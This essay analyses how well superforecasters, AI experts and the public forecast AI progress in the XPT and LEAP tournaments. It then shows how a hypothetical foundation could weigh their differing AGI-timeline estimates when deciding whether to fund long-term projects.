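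| Longest software task a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Most forecasters below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

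Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. This agrees with the XPT results, where the experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes. But he picked the questions himself, and several don't resolve until the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast for the length of software tasks, made in the spring of 2026, was slightly above the experts', which suggests that superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group by then.

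The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commenting on FRI's article pointed out that the set of hard problems had only 15 questions. When FRI asked for forecasts, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose only from three to five. Still, the median expert had not expected a model to reach 33% until the end of 2030.

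Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts, and other panelists may have made the same mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first step and expects two more points the next year will forecast too low.

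The median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, whereas most LEAP panelists gave lower figures for a year later. The survey's respondents may have been people who follow AI tests closely.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, earlier than almost everyone had expected. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, and in December 2024 the median published AI researcher had expected it around 2054. Todd warns that formal validation could take several years.

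Most of the forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. In 2022, the superforecasters expected slow economic change, which was the part of their view that didn't depend on AI's capabilities, and nothing in LEAP's results so far contradicts it.

### The scenario question

FRI at first misreported one of LEAP's best-known results. It described several possible states of AI at the end of 2030, including a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant, and a rapid one, in which it writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. FRI had presented these figures as the probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

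Suppose Marta is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which a quarter of the panel will call rapid, so she answers 25%. Tom thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 75% chance that nobody does, so he also answers 25%. But Tom sees a one in four chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while Marta sees none. We can't tell from the average answer whether the typical expert is more like Marta or Tom.

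Reading the 23% as a probability would also mean that the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030, while their later answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though the two are about equally demanding. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it shows how misleading the first version was for anyone interested in timelines.

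A reader raised the problem online in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then revised its report and launch article to describe the answers as shares of the panel. The blogger titotal, who had talked to FRI about the error, later published a full explanation of it.

The AGI question from the spring of 2026 avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but it still depends on the panel's opinion. Panelists might take years to agree that AGI exists after a system has met the definition, or they might agree too early. LEAP is also due to last three years, so nobody knows who would be voting in 2050. FRI's article confusingly gives a second definition in a footnote, which requires AGI to outperform the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top human is harder than beating the 90th percentile,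 but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than 90% of them in every occupation.

Another complaint concerned FRI's summary of the fifth wave, in February 2026, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that FRI's full report was more nuanced than its summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down competition from AI, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

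### News since the spring

The AGI dates are about half a year old, and some of the people most worried about AI have since moved to much earlier ones. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model that FRI used with the XPT forecasts, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

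The most influential new evidence is a METR report from 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version, saying it was proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Mother Jones also notes that the people making the most alarming predictions belong to a small community whose premises many others dispute.

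LEAP's panelists might have given earlier dates after this news. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, their spring forecasts imply about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 for the experts and about 4% for the superforecasters. If Kokotajlo is right, both groups will have been wrong by about the same amount.

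## Whose estimate of late AI should planners use?

Suppose that at the end of 2022 Marta runs a foundation and is considering funding an institute to train researchers. The institute would take decades to repay its cost, and would do so only if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2050. For the chance that AGI won't arrive by then, Marta can use the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 79.5% or the XPT AI domain experts' estimate of 54%.

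If Marta is considering only the institute, the choice of estimate changes its expected benefit by a factor of about 1.5, which is probably small compared with her other uncertainties about it. The choice matters more if she is comparing the institute with preparations for early AI, or planning for the next century. By 2026 superforecasters and AI experts nearly agreed about 2050, but if they disagree again, planners will need a reason to choose one group's estimate other than preferring its answer.

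### The case for superforecasters

Unlike most AI experts, superforecasters have shown their skill on questions whose answers later became known. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The superforecasters did this on many subjects, so their skill seems to consist of general habits, such as starting from base rates, that could carry over to AI.

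Superforecasters also have little to gain from AI arriving on any particular date, unlike the staff of AI companies and many safety researchers. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists.

The best reply to the suspicion that professional stakes lead experts to exaggerate AI progress is that the XPT's experts underestimated how much there would be by 2025. The suspicion fits hydrogen and carbon capture better, since specialists in those fields did expect too much.

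Superforecasters share assumptions too. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he recruited many of them personally and on a forum where they decide together what to work on next. Their answers on advanced AI moved closer together during the tournament, while the experts' answers spread apart. The superforecasters may have been learning from one another or settling on a common assumption, and either would have produced the same convergence.

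In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. If people who predict others' judgments well also tend to have good judgment, this is another reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates more.

This argument is of little use to someone planning around dates, because the finding is about danger. Accepting the experts' timelines would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap in extinction estimates, so a low estimate of danger is a poor guide to when a person expects AGI. A commenter on FRI's announcement also pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding records, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that people tend to notice examples they agree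 with.

### The case for AI experts

Anyone who follows the news has some working idea of how elections and wars go, but in 2022 few people outside AI understood how language models improve. Karger similarly argues that superforecasters have been accurate on ordinary geopolitical questions in ordinary times, but that when a technology is changing very fast, it may be necessary to ask the people at the frontier.

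The AI experts' record on AI is a better reason to favor their estimate than their technical knowledge. They gave about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did to the actual outcomes of the four AI benchmark questions. Technical knowledge alone isn't enough, because intelligence analysts had plenty of knowledge and superforecasters still beat them.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which the usual techniques seem to break down. He writes that some forecasting specialists think nothing strange has happened. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and because AI's abilities tend to improve together, all the misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one big miss. Other specialists suspect that taking a base rate and adjusting it slightly, which usually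 works better than reasoning from a big idea, works worse in AI, where the big idea would be scaling laws.

The experts' lead should count for little in a forecast about 2050 if the misses were one piece of bad luck. But if base rates are the wrong tool for AI, superforecasters who rely on them will keep giving dates that are too late for as long as the scaling laws hold. By 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than LEAP's experts did, which suggests that the problem wasn't permanent.

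A bigger problem for the superforecasters is that no one has shown their skill lasts over such a long period. A forecast made in October 2022 about the end of 2050 covers about 10,300 days, 34 times the 300 days in the study by Mellers and colleagues. But no one has shown that knowledge of AI helps over such a period either. In Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, specialist knowledge helped with questions about nuclear weapons but not with those about borders.

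Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect the short-range questions to settle who was right within two years. In 2024 he predicted muddled scores, with the experts possibly ahead on AI, which is roughly what FRI found in 2025.

Anyone who picks forecasters by their recent record on AI also has to consider the heads of the AI companies. Todd concludes that, for the most part, only they expected too much over the last 18 months, and only slightly. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. He adds that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme. Yet company leaders have a larger financial stake in these forecasts than almost anyone. A planner who rejects the superforecasters because of their record on AI and the company leaders because of their interests is applying a different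 standard to each.

### How people end up in each group

Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI was a century away had less reason to study its dangers than someone who thought it was twenty years away, so a survey of safety researchers will find early dates even if the evidence for them is weak. The effect should be smaller among ordinary machine-learning researchers, who have many other reasons to choose the field, and in 2022 their median dates were later than those of safety researchers.

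Forecasting tournaments may select for the opposite belief. Suppose a season has 20 independent questions about dramatic changes, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance that none of the changes happens is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. So in more than a third of seasons, a forecaster who says 0% every time will get a perfect score on these questions and beat one who correctly says 5%.

Over many seasons, a forecaster who always says 0% will eventually be wrong, but the scoring penalty is small. On such questions, the average Brier score is 0.095 for a forecaster who gives exactly the right probability and 0.100 for one who says 0%. That difference will hardly affect whom organizers select as the top 2% by score. Superforecasters may still take dramatic changes into account, but the way they are selected gives little assurance that they do. In the XPT, too, assuming no change scored better than the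 typical participant.

Participants also selected themselves into the XPT. Karger suspects that the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. He isn't very concerned about this, because the XPT experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. Three superforecasters told him they weren't joining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If both effects were large, the XPT drew less worried experts and more worried superforecasters than is typical, and the true gap between the groups on danger was wider than the measured one.

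A commenter on FRI's announcement argued that the experts may have been biased in the other direction. Superforecasters are used to spending their evenings on tournaments, but this is unusual for scientists, so those who agreed may have been especially open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could soon end the world. The commenter suggested giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group of university staff and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects. Comparing the third group's answers with the experts' would show how much of the difference comes from knowing about the risks and how much from being the sort of person who signs up.

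All of this is about danger, and we can only guess how far it applies to dates. Selection during recruitment might have made either group's dates too early or too late. The effect of selection into the field is clearer. It probably makes the safety researchers' dates too early, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Should planners split the difference?

Karger recommends running the calculation once with each group's number rather than averaging the two. Averaging assumes that the truth lies somewhere between them, and he thinks both groups could be wrong in the same direction. If the decision is the same either way, it is fairly robust to this disagreement. If it changes, the planner should be less confident in it. His example is the economist Matt Clancy's work on whether faster science is worth the danger of new technologies, where the conclusion depended heavily on whose estimates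 Clancy used.

He also explains when the size of a disagreement matters. If a planner multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do, an estimate of 3% gives ten times the expected damage that 0.3% does, although the two are less than three percentage points apart. Moving from 50% to 60% is a larger change in points but raises the expected damage by only a fifth. The estimates of late arrival by 2050 are closer to the second case, so a gap of more than 25 points has a modest effect on Marta's institute.

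Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, would have trusted the superforecasters more than the experts before she saw the results. But the superforecasters' estimates of some risks were lower than her own, and she then wanted to trust the experts more. She was rightly suspicious of this reaction, which planners will recognize. Marta would do better to write down how much weight she gives each group before she looks up the forecasts.

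Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups' estimates. The tournament removed his usual reasons for dismissing official opinion, since the participants had good track records, training in probability and no obvious motive to mislead. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. If we treat this as a weighted average of his own 33% and the experts' 3%, he gave the experts a weight of between about a quarter and two fifths.

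McCluskey's account of the tournament kept Alexander from going further. He was tempted to defer to the experts when he knew little about them or their expertise, but when he read their arguments, he recognized objections he had already rejected. This is a reasonable way to treat a specific bad argument but a risky general rule, because most people find their opponents' arguments weak, including people who are wrong. Alexander also considered acting mostly on the consensus while keeping a separate private estimate, so that others don't count the same opinions twice. Planners could easily keep the two separate by publishing their own estimate beside the borrowed ones.

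Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use some of these numbers at all. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that probabilities of AI-caused extinction are not based on a validated model, and that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts anyone's freedom. They limit this objection to existential risk, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also lack a validated model, but forecasters can at least be scored on milestones along the way.

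Karger also says that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives the outcome. Marta's board will probably feel the same. If she tells them that the chance of late arrival is 67%, they will ask why, and she will need a better answer than that she averaged two medians.

### The institute in 2022

Suppose the institute would cost $10 million and produce benefits worth $15 million if AGI arrives after 2050 or never, and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is the chance of late arrival multiplied by $15 million:

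| Whose estimate Marta uses | Chance of AGI after 2050 or never | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 79.5% | $11.9 million |
| Both groups equally | 67% | $10.0 million |
| Experts weighted 2.5 to 1 | 61% | $9.2 million |
| AI domain experts | 54% | $8.1 million |

The third row gives the experts 2.5 times the superforecasters' weight because of their better record on AI, so the calculation is (2.5 × 54% + 79.5%) ÷ 3.5. This suits someone like Marta, who started out trusting the two groups equally. Tom started out trusting the superforecasters three times as much as the experts. After the same evidence, he gives the experts a weight of 45%, and his estimate of the chance of late AI is 68%, seven points above Marta's.

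The choice of group changes the decision here because the benefit of $15 million is between $12.6 million and $18.5 million. Above that range, the institute would be worth paying for on either estimate, and below it, on neither. Few people could estimate the benefits of a research institute over thirty years that precisely, so Marta would learn more by studying the institute than by studying the forecasters.

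Suppose she could instead spend the money on preparations that help only if AGI arrives by 2050. The superforecasters gave that a 20.5% chance and the experts 46%, so the preparations are worth 2.2 times as much on the experts' forecast. If the institute would do 100 units of good when it works and the preparations 200, the preparations have the higher expected good on the experts' forecast, by 92 units to 54, and the institute has the higher expected good on the superforecasters' forecast, by 79.5 to 41. The preparations are the better choice if they would do more than 1.2 times as much good as the institute on the experts' forecast, or more than 3.9 times as much on the superforecasters'. Between those figures, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

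The choice also matters more for projects that take longer to produce benefits. The table's figures for 2040 and 2075 are estimates based on an assumed constant yearly chance of AGI between the dates the groups forecast.

| AGI hasn't arrived by the end of | Superforecasters | AI domain experts | Superforecasters' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 2040 | 89% | 70% | 1.3 |
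| 2050 | 79.5% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 2075 | 45% | 26% | 1.7 |
| 2100 | 25% | 13% | 1.9 |

Marta can reduce the problem by paying for a small institute now and deciding in 2030 whether to expand it. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, and neither group has changed its mind about the later years, the chance that it won't arrive by 2050 is 80% (0.795 ÷ 0.99) for the superforecasters and 59% (0.54 ÷ 0.91) for the experts. The multiple falls from 1.5 to 1.35. If there is still no AGI in 2040, it falls to under 1.2. The drawback of waiting is that the institute would train fewer people in the meantime.

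Karger's warning that both groups could be wrong still applies, and two estimates from the time show how far outside their range the answer could lie. Samotsvety's forecast left only a 37% chance of AGI arriving after 2050 or never. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives results from Epoch's model of transformative AI with three sets of inputs. The chance of late arrival is 62% with the superforecasters' inputs, 51% with those of the experts of all kinds, and 30% with Epoch's own defaults. Switching from the superforecasters' inputs to the experts' changes the result by a factor of 1.2, while switching to Epoch's changes it by a factor of two. At 30%, the institute would need to bring benefits of over $33 million to be worth its cost.

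### The institute in 2026

If Marta repeats the exercise with LEAP's forecasts from the spring of 2026, the superforecasters now give the lower chance of AGI after 2050 or never, about 56% compared with the experts' 60%. The expected value of the $15 million benefit is $8.4 million using the superforecasters' forecast and $9.0 million using the experts'. Weighting the groups equally gives a 58% chance, and weighting the experts 2.5 to 1 gives 59%. The two groups' forecasts now lead to different decisions only if the benefit is between about $16.7 million and $17.9 million.

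If Marta had relied on the superforecasters both times, her expected benefit would have fallen by 30%, from $11.9 million to $8.4 million. The year she consulted them therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of group had in 2022. Karger compares forecasts like these with the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations of growth and unemployment. Those surveys are useful largely because they are repeated. A foundation that commits money for thirty years based on one survey ignores most of the forecasts' value.

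Because the groups agreed closely in 2026, the wording of the question also matters more than the choice of group. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that AI could do every task by 2042 and all occupations by 2098, dates that fall on opposite sides of 2050. Marta has to decide which event would make her institute pointless. The earlier date is closer to what she needs if its graduates would stop being useful once machines could do their research more cheaply, and the later date is closer if they would stay useful as long as people preferred to employ people.

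Alexander also raises the possibility that planners could ask an AI system, since he says the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they aren't ready for this purpose. He writes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress, and that nobody has tested them over decades. Specialists at FRI told him that when an AI forecaster is asked to assume that short timelines are right, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without really working out what the assumption implies.

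### AGI after 2100 or never

Some plans depend on what happens after 2100. For example, Marta's foundation has a fund that it intends to spend in the 22nd century on work that AGI would make unnecessary. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never, and the experts gave 13%. The fund is therefore worth nearly twice as much on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts', while the institute is worth 1.5 times as much.

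Marta could apply the 2.5 to 1 weight, which gives about 16%, but the evidence for that weight comes from the first three years of a 78-year forecast. A more defensible method uses the experts' yearly chance up to 2050 and the superforecasters' after that, which gives 17%. Equal weights give 19%. Using the range from 13% to 25% is more honest than choosing one of these figures.

Nothing so far has directly tested the forecasts for the second half of the century, and little will for a long time. If 2050 passes without AGI, that will favor the superforecasters by about 1.5 to 1 (79.5 ÷ 54). If AGI arrives at some point before 2100, that alone will favor the experts by less than 1.2 to 1 (87 ÷ 74.8). Even if it hasn't arrived by 2100, that will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.9 to 1.

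By 2026 both of LEAP's groups gave late transformative AI a 20% chance. Their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right, though it is convenient for planners. Both groups saw the same news between 2022 and 2026, and nearly all of it was about how fast AI was improving. We can learn little from that about what could hold AI back for 75 years. The 20% also combines very different futures, including a permanent ban, a technical barrier, a collapse of civilization and a panel that can't agree on whether AI has become transformative. The fund would be useful in only some of these futures.

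The discount rate matters as much to a fund like this as the choice of forecasters. If Marta discounts the future by 2% a year, a dollar spent at the end of 2100 is worth about 21 cents at the end of 2022. If she discounts it by 3%, it is worth 10 cents. That one percentage point changes the value of the fund by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than switching from the superforecasters' estimate to the experts' does.

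### When disagreement within a group matters more

A planner who asks one superforecaster and one expert, instead of reading the group medians, will get answers that depend on whom she asks as well as on their groups. If the groups are the same size, the variance of everyone's answers is the variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap between the group averages. In 2022, half the gap between the groups' probabilities of late arrival was about 13 percentage points, using medians in place of averages. So if people typically differed from their own group's average by more than 13 points, differences within the groups accounted for more of the variance than the difference between them.

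Superforecasters may well have given more probability to late transformative AI than AI experts did. Members of one XPT team gave probabilities from 15% to 40% for AGI by 2050, and another team reported 55%. These figures don't settle whether the two groups differed, because the teams mixed superforecasters and experts.

As of 2026, the choice between the two groups makes little difference. Averaging their probabilities of late arrival would move each by about two points, and their median dates are only three years apart. The typical LEAP expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years. In LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between experts contributed about as much to the variation in forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty did. If that holds for AGI, a planner who relies on one expert is taking a much bigger gamble than one who chooses the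 experts as a group over the superforecasters.

Averaging removes most of this when the group is large. If answers typically differ from the group average by 13 points, the average of 30 people has a typical error of about 2.4 points due to who happened to take part, and the average of five has an error of about 6. About thirty superforecasters answered the 2022 question, but only five AI domain experts did, so the experts' 54% could easily have been 48% or 60% with five other people. The gap between the groups is still several times the superforecasters' error, but only about four times the experts' error, assuming the five were a fair sample.

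Averaging also requires a choice between the median and the mean. FRI reports medians, which a single extreme answer can't distort. But if Marta thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, she needs the mean to calculate an expected benefit. For late arrival by 2050, the two are probably close, because the answers are in the middle of the scale. For "after 2100 or never", they could be far apart. If five experts say 3%, 8%, 13%, 30% and 60%, their median is 13%, the same as the real group's, but their mean is 23%, almost as high as the superforecasters' median. Using means might therefore close or widen the twofold gap between the groups on this question, depending on one or two extreme answers.
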